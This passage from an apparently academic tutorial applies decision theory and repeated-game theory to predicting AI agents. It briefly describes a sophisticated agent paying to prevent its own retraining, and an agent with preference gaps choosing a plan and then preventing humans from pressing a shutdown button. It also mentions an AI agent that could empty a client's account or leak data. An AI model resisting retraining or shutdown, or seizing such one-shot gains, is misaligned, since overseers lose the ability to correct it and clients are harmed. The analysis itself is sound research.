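Suppose the agent can pay at time 0 to lock itself out of the early reward. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 5.33 − 5 = 0.33 immediately, or up to 1 out of the later reward, because 15 at time 2 is worth 15/3 = 5 at time 0. The naive and resolute agents would pay nothing because both expect to wait anyway, though only the resolute agent will.

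The three agents also come apart if a client offers them 5.2 at time 0 and no lock is available:

| Agent | Reasoning at time 0 | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waiting for 16 is worth 5.33, so it refuses | 10 at time 1 |
| Sophisticated | It would take the 10, which is worth only 5, so it accepts | 5.2 at time 0 |
| Resolute | Waiting for 16 is worth 5.33, so it refuses | 16 at time 2 |

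These agents have the same preferences at every moment and face the same options. Even an overseer who had measured the discounting formula perfectly would still have three predictions to choose from, and backward induction gives only the one for the sophisticated agent. The agent's record may not help much, because the naive and sophisticated agents both take the 10 every time without the lock or the early offer.

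Someone can also change an agent's preferences, for instance when a developer retrains it halfway through a job. A sophisticated agent that expected this would predict its later choices from its future preferences but judge the results by its present ones. It might then give something up to prevent the retraining, for the same reason that it would pay for the lock. A naive agent would not anticipate that its later choices would conflict with its present preferences.

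Naive choice can cause trouble even when preferences stay the same. In the standard money pump from the first section, an agent with cyclic preferences may plan to make two swaps and stop with B. Gustafsson points out that, at the start, the agent rejects A minus the fee because it could have A itself. Once it has B, it can no longer get A without the fee, so it pays the fee after all.

### Can it be rational to keep to a plan?

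The main argument for resolute choice is that it avoids losses the agent can foresee. The sophisticated agent pays for the lock to get 16 at time 2, while the resolute agent gets the same 16 without paying. The agent never prefers the first result to the second. In the Upfront Money Pump from the previous section, a resolute agent could likewise refuse all three offers and keep A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) notes that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness".

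Gustafsson thinks resolute choice loses its appeal once its defenders explain how an agent keeps to an earlier plan. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

The most direct explanation is that the agent acts against its preferences. At time 1 it would choose an option worth 8 over an option worth 10. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about. A defender of keeping to the plan can answer that the plan still serves the agent's ends, because carrying it out is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that never having adopted the plan is no longer possible at time 1, and that the alternative is now the option worth 10, which the agent prefers.

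Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent instead, so that it comes to prefer waiting or becomes unable to do anything else. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option to the problem. An agent that can change its preferences or remove its other options at time 0 has a free version of the lock, and the decision tree should include it. Someone could also add a penalty to that option large enough that the agent rejects it, and then the original problem returns. If an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, that also seems to confirm that something was wrong with them.

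In other accounts, the agent cares about keeping to its earlier plans. Some philosophers describe this as a second-order preference, a preference about which of its preferences to act on. Gustafsson answers that it belongs among the agent's overall preferences, like everything else the agent cares about. In the example, keeping to the plan would then have to be worth more than 2 to the agent at time 1. He thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because having once decided to do something is no reason to do it now. He also thinks it is irrational to want to avoid being money-pumped when the chance to keep one's money has already gone, because that chance is a sunk cost.

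(The sixth account requires the agent to follow its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. It doesn't help with the delayed reward, but it becomes important when an agent can't rank its options.)

A defender of resolute choice can object that much of this assumes separability, the view that only the agent's present preferences over its remaining options count, which already rules out giving weight to an earlier plan. Rabinowicz sides with Gustafsson, since he holds that rationality applies to single actions. The disagreement seems hard to resolve by argument, because each side can point to a result of the other's view that looks absurd. An agent that ignores its earlier plans may pay for something it could have had for free, while one that keeps to them may turn down what it prefers.

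An overseer doesn't have to decide whether keeping to a plan is rational, because developers may have trained an agent to do it even if it isn't. They may also have trained this in different ways, which lead to different predictions. Suppose that keeping to its plan is worth 3 to an agent. When the early reward is 10, the agent would gain only 2 by deviating, so it waits. If that reward unexpectedly turns out to be 12 at time 1, it would gain 4, so it deviates and takes the reward. An agent that had made itself unable to deviate would wait in both cases.

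### Options the agent can't rank

Backward induction also requires the agent to prefer one of the options at the last node or to be indifferent between them. An agent that meets this condition for any two options has complete preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Philosophers call a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to one option a preferential gap.

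People in AI safety often argue that a highly capable AI agent wouldn't have such gaps. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of the possible results. (A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) On this argument, capable agents would avoid dominated strategies, so they would maximise expected utility, which requires complete preferences.

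Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none that proves an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness, but the theorem is not about dominated strategies. Theorems about sure losses from bets do concern domination, but they constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

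That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that one can reject. Gustafsson's pump for completeness starts with an agent that has A and has a gap between A and B that small charges don't close. A trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the problem:

| Offer | If the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| First | It has A minus one charge |
| Second | It has A minus two charges |
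| Third | It has B |
| Fourth | It has B minus one charge |

An agent that refuses every offer keeps A and pays nothing. Gustafsson assumes the agent is cautious, meaning that it avoids an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better.

1. At the fourth offer the agent has a gap between A and B minus a charge, so it might choose either.
2. At the third offer, refusing might therefore lead to B minus a charge, and it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B. The agent accepts B.
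3. The second offer is then a choice between A minus two charges and B. There is a gap here too, so it might choose either.
4. At the first offer, refusing might lead to A minus two charges, and it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A minus one charge. The agent accepts and pays for what it already had.

Thornley answers with a policy under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy would not accept B minus a charge at the fourth offer, because it has just refused B. It also would not accept A minus two charges after refusing A minus one charge. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and it ends up with A or B without paying any charge.

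The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can look ahead. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C, and it prefers B. The policy could force it to act against that preference only by ruling out B as worse than A. But then C is also worse than A, because the agent's preferences are transitive. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both later options were worse than A and taken A.

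Gustafsson had already considered a very similar policy, the sixth account of resoluteness. He grants that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but he sees no reason why rationality would. At the fourth offer, the agent doesn't prefer A to B minus a charge. The only reason against choosing B minus a charge was that B was better, and B is no longer available.

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks what advanced artificial agents will do, so they are partly answering different questions. Thornley needs only that these agents can follow the policy and have a good reason to. His argument defeats the claim that gaps must lead to losses, but it leaves open whether training will produce agents that follow such a policy. There could also be pressure towards coherence without a theorem that guarantees it, and Grace (2021) defends a view of this kind in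 *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

### Do the gaps last?

Petersen turned the idea into a formal choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent may follow any plan that is acceptable by its preferences, unless that plan was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier node. He proves that the rule protects both naive and sophisticated agents from sure losses when they know the whole decision tree. If the tree includes chance events, the proof for naive agents, but not the one for sophisticated agents, requires that the probability of each event be independent of what the agent plans to do after it.

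Whether gaps last matters because Thornley had proposed using them to design an agent that doesn't resist being shut down. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. They picture two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first likes anchovy more than either and the second likes it less than either. The pair therefore has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. The second friend vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and the first vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so the pair can get stuck with mushroom.

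The friends can do better with a contract in which each gives up some vetoes at random. Suppose they would get 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. The friend who dislikes anchovy always gives up his veto, and the other gives up his with a probability of one half. On average they eat 30 fewer mushroom pizzas, 30 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas, and both prefer this result. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences would bind or modify itself to complete them.

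Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as an outline and list several holes in it. The friends look ahead when they sign the contract but afterwards judge each swap in isolation. If they also looked ahead when swapping, they might accept mushroom in place of pepperoni because they expected to swap it for sausage, which both like best. The argument would then have to count what each pizza is worth as a step towards later swaps, which can change over time. The argument is more convincing when something else looks ahead. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process may shape the preferences of a system that will later judge each offer by itself.

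Petersen also argues that an agent that follows his rule and knows its decision tree wouldn't gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, since it may pick any acceptable plan at the start. If it discovers unforeseen choices along the way, its earlier refusals can settle some of the later ones, but only up to a limit. If its options fall into groups and it can compare options only within a group, the number of options between which its choice stays arbitrary never falls below the number of groups. The proof doesn't cover chance events.

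Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's article that this does little to help someone who wants to switch the agent off. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen's main reply is that the agent was free to pick a different plan. That is true, but it doesn't help an overseer who arrives after the agent has picked one.

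### Predicting an agent with gaps

Before such an agent starts, the overseer can predict only a range of results. With the four offers, an agent that follows Thornley's policy will end up with A or B without paying, but nobody can tell from its preferences which one.

The range of choices an agent might make may shrink once it has started acting. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Nobody can predict which it will choose, but once it starts walking, anyone can tell which it will reach.

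The overseer also needs to know the agent's history. An overseer who sees only the last of the four offers can't tell whether the agent will keep A or take B minus a charge, but one who knows that the agent has just refused B can predict that it will keep A. With the method of Catonini and Penta, an overseer who took over partway through could ignore the past, but this doesn't work for an agent whose rule depends on the past.

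Gaps in an agent's preferences are hard to find, because an agent that has to choose will pick an option even when it finds the options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because people usually have to pick one of two answers and can't report that they find them incomparable. This can make a fully rational person look less than rational. An overseer who tests an agent in the same way will record gaps as preferences or as indifference. A better test is to repeat the choice with a small bonus added first to one option and then to the other. If the agent's choices stay mixed in both cases, it probably has a gap.

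### How far ahead an agent can predict itself

Even an agent with complete and stable preferences needs beliefs about its own later beliefs to reason by backward induction. If it faces four choices, its first depends on what it expects to do at the second. Its second choice will depend on what it then believes it will do at the third, and its third on what it then believes it will do at the fourth.

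Bacharach (1992), in *Backward induction and beliefs about oneself*, points out that people can hold only a limited number of such layers. He argues that some standard solutions of games require more, so we can't show those solutions to be rational in the usual sense. The same then applies to problems with only one agent.

In the standard money pump, one layer of prediction can change whether an agent accepts the first swap. The agent starts with A and is offered C for A, then B for C, then A minus a fee for B, and it prefers what it is offered each time. An agent that treats every swap as its last accepts the first one, and so does an agent that reasons backward from the final offer. But an agent that predicts its next choice, and assumes it will treat that choice as its last, expects to swap C for B. It refuses the first swap because it expects to end up with B and prefers A.

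Adding one layer of foresight changes the agent's first move from accepting to refusing, and adding a second changes it back. An overseer who knows that the agent looks ahead, but not how far, can't predict whether it will accept or refuse.

Bacharach solves this by changing what counts as a rational choice. He draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. By analogy, a choice could be rational because a reliable method produced it, even if the agent can't hold all the beliefs that would justify it. This seems a natural way to think about software. A program can solve a tree with a hundred nodes by starting at the end and storing one result per node, without representing ninety-nine layers of belief. But it still relies on its later self to act on those results.

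Limited computing time can also keep an agent from choosing rationally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms of rationality. An agent with one of these utility functions has to approximate, and its errors may differ from the overseer's.

An overseer can test how far ahead an agent looks by giving it increasingly long problems in which each extra layer changes the best first move. Short problems aren't enough, because an agent that can manage only two such layers will solve every problem with up to three choices but may get the first move wrong in one with four.

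## Repeated interaction with and without a known last round

Backward induction starts from the last choice, so it works only if both sides can identify that choice. Many AI agents do one job after another for the same client, and nobody may know which job will be the last. What the two sides know about when the work will end can completely change the prediction, even if their goals stay the same.

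Game theorists call the game that the two sides play in each round the stage game, and the number of rounds the horizon. The stage game here is mostly a prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs, the agent's first:

| | Client cooperates | Client defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

After each round both sides see what the other did, and each wants the largest total.

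### Unravelling from a known last round

Suppose both sides know that there will be exactly ten rounds.

1. In round 10 there is no future to protect. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Both defect, whatever happened before.
2. In round 9 both expect defection in round 10 anyway, so cooperating now can't buy anything later. Both defect.
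3. The same reasoning applies to round 8, then to round 7, and so on back to round 1.

Each side gets 10 in total, although ten rounds of cooperation would have given each 30. This spread of defection from the last round to the first is called unravelling. A longer horizon only increases the loss. Over a thousand rounds, each side gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

The two sides choose at the same time, so the game doesn't have perfect information, and the algorithm for trees doesn't apply directly. But after each round the remaining rounds form a subgame, so subgame perfection leads to the same steps.

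Each step of the argument needs different assumptions. In round 10, the agent only has to know its payoffs and that the round is the last. It would defect whatever it believed about the client. In round 9, defecting is clearly best only if the agent expects that nothing it does now will change the client's choice in round 10, which it can infer from the client's rationality. In round 8, the agent must also expect the client to defect in round 9 regardless, which requires it to believe that the client believes the agent is rational. Each earlier round adds another layer of belief about rationality, so the first of ten rounds needs nine layers.

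Partial distrust of the theory is enough to break the chain. Suppose that in round 9 the agent is sure the client is about to cooperate, and gives probability *p* to the client cooperating again in round 10 if the agent cooperates now. If the agent defects now, the client will certainly defect in round 10. Cooperating now and defecting in round 10 is worth 3 + 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*, while defecting twice is worth 5 + 1 = 6. The agent should therefore cooperate in round 9 if *p* is above one half. Doubt about what type of agent one is facing can produce such expectations, as the next section explains. An overseer can therefore predict the agent's choice in the last round with far more confidence than its choice in the first.

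A second argument reaches the same result without considering what would happen after an unexpected move. Suppose each side has a definite strategy in a Nash equilibrium, and somebody cooperates in at least one round when both follow their strategies. In the last such round, a player who cooperates could gain immediately by defecting instead. They would lose nothing afterwards, because they would get 1 in every later round under the equilibrium and can secure at least that by defecting. So nobody cooperates in any round when both sides follow such an equilibrium. This resembles Aumann's 1998 argument for the centipede, and it means that even empty threats cannot sustain cooperation in the repeated dilemma.

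### Twenty towns and one chain store

Empty threats do matter in the chain store game, which Selten published in 1978. His chain has branches in twenty towns, instead of the two in the first section's version. Each town has the same payoffs as before: 5 for the chain and 1 for the newcomer if she stays out, 2 each if they share the market, and 0 each if the chain fights.

The two-town argument applies to each town in turn, from the twentieth back to the first. Every newcomer therefore enters, and the chain always shares, earning a total of 20 × 2 = 40.

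A chain that fought any newcomer in the first seventeen towns and shared in the last three could do much better. If its reputation kept the first seventeen newcomers out, it would make 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them entered and the chain fought them all, it would make 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but thought deterrence was the more convincing guide to what a sensible person would do.

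Backward induction solves this game in the same way as the repeated dilemma, but it needs stronger assumptions, beginning with the last town. The newcomer there has to form a belief about the chain, and she should enter only if she thinks the chain is more likely than not to share. Subgame perfection rules out the chain's empty threat to fight, but only by relying on what newcomers would expect after a fight that, according to the theory, will never happen. This reliance gives rise to the backward induction paradox, so an overseer should trust the prediction for the chain less than the one for the dilemma.

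Both arguments involve solving a single round and then repeating the answer, which works only if payoffs are separable across rounds. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, define a weak version of this condition. If a player likes one result of the stage game at least as much as another, then replacing the second with the first in a single round, with all other rounds unchanged, must never make the whole series worse for that player.

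A bonus for an unbroken record violates the condition. Suppose there are two towns, and a bank will pay the chain 3 at the end if it has never shared a market. If the chain hasn't shared in the first town, then in the second town fighting brings 0 + 3 = 3 and sharing brings 2. The chain would therefore fight, so the second newcomer stays out. This makes fighting in the first town worth 0 + 5 + 3 = 8. Sharing in the first town would lose the bonus and lead to sharing in the second, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4. Since the chain would fight in both towns, both newcomers stay out, and the chain makes 5 + 5 + 3 = 13.

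Backward induction still solves this game when applied to the whole tree, but solving a single town on its own gives the wrong prediction. The same can happen with an AI agent whose developer rewards it for a clean record over a hundred jobs. An overseer who looks only at the payoffs of the last job would expect shoddy work, even though the whole reward may depend on that job.

Sakahara and Sato identify another assumption that matters over enormous horizons, called huge transitivity. It requires that no chain of "at least as good" steps, however long, leads to something worse. The assumption matters because one compares two long series by changing the result in one round after another and relying on the steps to add up. Someone who can't tell a billion dollars from a billion and one may see no difference at each step and still care about the total, much as the coffee drinker in an earlier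 section can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two. Without huge transitivity, repeating a worse result might even come out better overall.

### A known end that leaves play open

A known last round doesn't always lead to unravelling. In 1985 Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed that it may not if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the agent and the client play the following game twice, each time choosing C, D or E at the same moment:

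| | Client picks C | Client picks D | Client picks E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks E | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

C and D work like cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If the game is played only once, C can't be part of a definite equilibrium, because anyone facing C does better with D. Both players picking D is an equilibrium, and so is both picking E, because a player who switches alone gets 0.

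Now suppose both sides plan to pick C in the first round. If both do, they will pick E in the second round; otherwise, they will pick D.

1. In the second round, the plan always calls for an equilibrium of the stage game. Nobody can gain by departing from it, whatever happened in the first round.
2. In the first round, picking C brings 4 now and 3 later, for a total of 7.
3. Picking D instead brings 5 now and 1 later, for a total of 6. Picking E brings only 0 + 1.

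Both therefore pick C in the first round, and the plan is subgame perfect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the second round is the same whatever happens in the first, so a player who defects in the first round loses nothing in the second. Here the players can use the second round to reward or punish what happened in the first, and the punishment is credible because D is the best reply to D.

The known last round still rules out C in the second round, but it no longer determines the rest of play. Picking E twice and picking D twice are also subgame perfect, and they give each side 6 and 2 respectively. An overseer who knows the payoffs, the horizon and that both sides are rational can't predict even the first move. The range of equilibrium outcomes grows with more rounds. In a two-player game where each side does better in one stage-game equilibrium than in another, a long enough known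 horizon allows almost all the equilibrium outcomes that an open horizon does.

The plan has a weakness if the two sides can talk between rounds. After the agent has picked D in the first round, both would rather play E for 3 each than carry out the punishment for 1 each. If the agent expects the client to agree to skip the punishment, picking D brings 5 + 3 = 8, more than the 7 from keeping to the plan. An overseer who relies on such a punishment therefore has to know whether the client would carry it out.

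### No last round in sight

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes possible when there is no round both sides know to be the last. Suppose there is a chance δ after every round that another follows. The number of rounds is then finite in practice, but at the start of every round, both sides can expect the same number of rounds to remain.

The simplest strategy that can sustain cooperation is called grim, or the grim trigger. It cooperates until the first defection by either side, and then defects for good. Suppose the client follows it and nobody has defected yet. If the agent always cooperates, it can expect

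3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ).

If it defects now, it gets 5 in this round and then 1 in every later one, because the client will defect from then on:

5 + δ + δ² + ... = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ, the chance of another round, has to be at least 1/2. With a 90% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. With a 30% chance, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

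Delaying defection doesn't help the agent, since it would face the same comparison in any later round. Once either player has defected, permanent defection is the best reply to permanent defection, so the threat is credible. Two players using grim trigger are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2.

At δ = 1/2 the interaction lasts two rounds on average. Rational players defect in both rounds if they know there will be exactly two, but may cooperate for as long as the interaction lasts if they know only the average. The δ needed for cooperation depends on the payoffs. If defecting on a cooperator brought 4 instead of 5, a δ of 1/3 would be enough.

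Cooperation can fail even when the end is uncertain, if there is a known latest possible round. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, but the agent's contract expires after round 100 at the latest. If play reaches round 100, both sides know it is the last and defect. They can foresee this in round 99, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round, even though the interaction will probably end before round 100. A fixed date for replacing an AI agent can therefore change what it does from the first day, if its goals don't extend beyond that date and the client's interest in the relationship ends there too.

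An open horizon also doesn't help sustain cooperation if defecting ends the relationship. An example is what Seven calls the Maas game, in which two players share a resource that either can plunder. The following numbers satisfy his conditions. In round *t*, a player who plunders alone gets 5*t* and the other gets *t*. If both plunder, each gets 2*t*. Any plundering ends the game. If neither plunders, each gets 1, and there is a 90% chance of another round.

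The prize grows from round to round, but from round 30 at the latest it no longer grows fast enough to make up for the risk that the game ends first. From then on, plundering immediately is better than any plan that waits, whatever the other player does, so this point acts like a last round. One round earlier, a player who expects the other to plunder next round gets 5*t* by plundering now, while waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2(*t* + 1) = 1.8*t* + 2.8, which is less in every round. If the other player also plunders now, joining in brings 2*t* instead of *t*.

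The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players plunder in the first round and get 2 each, though each could have expected 10 if they had left the resource alone for good. A grim player can't prevent this, because there are no later rounds in which to punish anyone. An AI agent that can empty an account or leak a client's data in one step is in a situation closer to this game than to the repeated dilemma. The prospect of future work will restrain it only if it values that work more than the largest prize it will ever be able to take.

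### The folk theorem and what it costs the predictor

Grim cooperation is only one of many equilibria of the open-ended dilemma. Permanent defection is another, since nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. Between the two lies a great variety of patterns, which the two sides can sustain by threatening to defect for good after any departure. With a 90% chance of another round, all of the following are subgame-perfect equilibria:

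| Pattern | Agent's average per round | Client's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |
| They take turns defecting on each other | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The client always cooperates, the agent only in every other round | 4 | 1.5 |

In the last pattern, the client knowingly lets the agent exploit it half the time, because 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get after a breakdown.

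Game theorists knew in the 1950s that such results hold in general, long before anyone published them, so they call the general result the folk theorem. It has several versions. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any combination of average payoffs that is possible in the stage game, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the dilemma, each player can secure 1 by always defecting, so an equilibrium can produce nearly any feasible combination that gives each player more than 1.

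Rational agents can cooperate when there is no known last round, but their choices are harder to predict. The assumption of rationality gave a single forecast for every round of the ten-round dilemma, whereas without a known end it is compatible with either cooperation or defection in the first round, and with average payoffs for the agent anywhere from 1 to more than 4. An agent that suddenly defects in round 51 after fifty rounds of cooperation may still be rational, and may have been following the same pattern all along.

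An overseer who calculates that an agent is too impatient for permanent mutual cooperation can't conclude that it will always defect. If δ is below 1/2, the threshold for grim, the players can't sustain permanent mutual cooperation, because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection. But they may still be able to take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. The player who cooperates first gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on, for an expected total of 5δ/(1 − δ²). If it refuses, it gets 1 in every round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − δ). Taking turns is at least as good for that player if δ is at least 1/4.

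Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, discuss repetition as a way to get AI agents to cooperate and see its many equilibria as one of its main problems. An agent has to work out which equilibrium the others are playing before it can play its part. They also describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear about defections against others and may defect in response. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly went from everyone to no one. Small errors in an overseer's estimates of payoffs or patience can therefore lead to completely wrong predictions.

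### What learning can narrow down

Something other than rationality has to determine which of these futures occurs, such as a custom, an explicit agreement, or the way the agents learn about each other. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) examines learning among agents built on language models with no special training for such games.

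Each agent in Kang's model has a finite list of strategies that the other might be following and assigns a probability to each. It updates these probabilities as it watches the other play. To act, it draws one strategy at random according to the probabilities and plans the best reply to it. Kang chose this rule because language models generate their answers by random sampling and don't reliably pick the option with the highest expected payoff.

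The agent loses less from the random draw as it becomes surer of the other's strategy. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the agent's own beliefs imply an expected loss, compared with the best plan, of at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent assigns 90% to one strategy and 10% to another, this limit is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18.

The result for these agents rests on several assumptions:

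- The game has no end, everyone sees all past moves, and the stage game doesn't belong to a class of adversarial games in which learning and choosing well can conflict. (Rock-paper-scissors is one example of what this excludes.)
- The other's true strategy is on the agent's list from the start, with a probability above zero.
- As play goes on, the agent's probabilities concentrate on the true strategy, or on others that would give the agent the same payoffs whatever it did from then on.
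- The agent carries out the plans it selects.

Kang proves that under these assumptions, for any margin above zero, play almost surely reaches a point after which it stays within that margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain more than the margin by changing its own strategy. A further version of the result covers agents that don't know their own payoffs at first and must learn them from noisy observations.

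The second assumption is the most demanding. The other agent is learning too, so its true strategy includes how it will react to everything it might learn, and the list has to include that exact strategy. John Nachbar had shown that agents can't in general both learn such strategies and respond optimally to them in every situation that might arise. Kang avoids this by requiring accurate predictions only for the situations that play actually reaches. But an overseer would still have to check that real agents' lists are wide enough, and the theorem doesn't give a limit on how long play will take to settle.

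Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agents end up close to *some* equilibrium, and the folk theorem allows a great many. When Kang tests for this kind of convergence in a prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success. The overseer can therefore expect the agents' behavior to become stable, and can then try to infer the pattern from their record, but can't predict it in advance.

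The forecast is much more precise for agents that look only one round ahead. Kang also considers agents that predict only the other's next move and choose the best reply for that round. Under similar assumptions, they end up in an equilibrium of the stage game. The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, in which both agents defect. If an overseer can establish that two agents look only one round ahead, the lack of a known last round no longer makes their choices difficult to predict.

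### Deposits that change the last round

Two proposals from 2026 aim to get players to cooperate even when everyone knows which round is last. One, *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), changes the payoffs so that backward induction leads to cooperation. Players can pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after each round. They get their deposits back at the end, but the first player to break the agreed plan forfeits theirs. After a breach, everyone switches to an equilibrium of the stage game and stops paying deposits.

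For example, suppose a prisoner's dilemma lasts three rounds, the plan is to cooperate in every round and to deposit 2.5 after the first, and a payoff counts the same whenever it arrives.

1. In round 3, cooperating brings 3 plus the deposit, or 5.5. Defecting brings 5.
2. In round 2, cooperating brings 3 and leads to the 5.5 in round 3, for a total of 8.5. Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in round 3, and the deposit is gone.
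3. After round 1, paying the deposit costs 2.5 and leads to 8.5, so it is worth 6. Refusing to pay counts as a breach and leads to two rounds of mutual defection, worth 2.
4. In round 1, cooperating brings 3 + 6 = 9. Defecting brings 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

Nobody has to force the players to pay, since paying is in their interest when the time comes. The deposit has to be at least as large as what a player would gain by defecting in the last round, which is 5 − 3 = 2 here. Salizzoni and colleagues show that in the prisoner's dilemma no scheme works with a smaller deposit, however long the game lasts. Two rounds aren't quite enough with these payoffs. In the first round, before anyone has paid, cooperating would bring 3 + 3 and defecting 5 + 1. Both total 6, so an agent that is even slightly impatient would defect.

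The paper's general theorem covers any stage game and players who value later payoffs less than earlier ones. If the threat of returning to a stage-game equilibrium would be more than enough to sustain a pattern of play over an endless horizon, then for every long enough finite horizon, some deposit scheme makes that pattern subgame perfect. Impatient players lose a little by having their money tied up, but this loss stays bounded as the horizon grows, while the total deposit can grow with every round. For most versions of the prisoner's dilemma that the paper takes from earlier studies, two or three rounds are enough.

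The scheme can't produce cooperation where it would fail even without a known last round. With the payoffs used here, a player must value a payoff in the next round at more than half of the same payoff now, the same threshold as for grim. The intermediary must also observe what everyone did, hold the money and follow refund rules it announced beforehand. Observing defection is easy when it means not paying a bill, but hard when it means doing careless work that looks fine. The agent must also care about getting the deposit back, and an AI agent that puts up its developer's money may not, unless its goals include the developer's finances.

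### Following a plan equally reliably in every round

The other proposal leaves the payoffs unchanged and restricts the strategies. Seven considers players who must each pick a single probability of following a plan and use it at every history, with a fresh random draw each time. If no player can do better by switching to a different probability, Seven calls the result a simple Nash equilibrium.

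In the repeated dilemma the plan is grim. A player who departs from it defects where grim would cooperate, and cooperates where grim would defect. Seven proves that following grim with certainty is a simple Nash equilibrium for both players exactly when

(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*).

*H* is the number of rounds, *R* the reward for mutual cooperation (3), *P* the payoff from mutual defection (1), and *T* the temptation payoff from defecting on a cooperator (5). With these values, the condition becomes 2(*H* − 1) ≥ 4, so cooperation holds when there are at least three rounds.

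The formula is easiest to understand for an agent that becomes very slightly less reliable, because its first departure is then about equally likely in each of the *H* rounds. The departure brings an immediate gain of *T* − *R*. It is followed by an average of (*H* − 1)/2 rounds of punishment, each of which lowers the agent's payoff by about *R* − *P*. The agent has no reason to become less reliable if the average total loss from punishment is at least as large as the gain.

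With two rounds, the gain is 2 and the average loss is 1, so the agent prefers to be less reliable. Its best choice against a grim client is to follow the plan with probability 2/3, which earns it 6⅓ on average instead of 6. With three rounds, the gain and the loss are both 2 for a very small reduction in reliability, and any larger reduction makes the agent worse off, so full reliability is its best choice.

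An ordinary rational agent would cooperate twice and defect in round 3, earning 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 instead of 9. An agent of Seven's kind can't do this, because if it becomes more likely to defect in the last round, it becomes equally likely to defect in the earlier ones, so unravelling never starts.

The same restriction changes the three-node centipede from the section on the paradox. Suppose the client always extends the project, and the agent extends with probability *p* at both of its nodes. The agent's expected payoff is 2 + 2*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = 1, where it gets 3. Ending the project at node 3 would give it 4, but any chance of ending it there comes with the same chance of ending it at node 1 for 2. The restriction makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because stopping at node 1 is still an equilibrium if the client would extend with a probability of at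 most one third.

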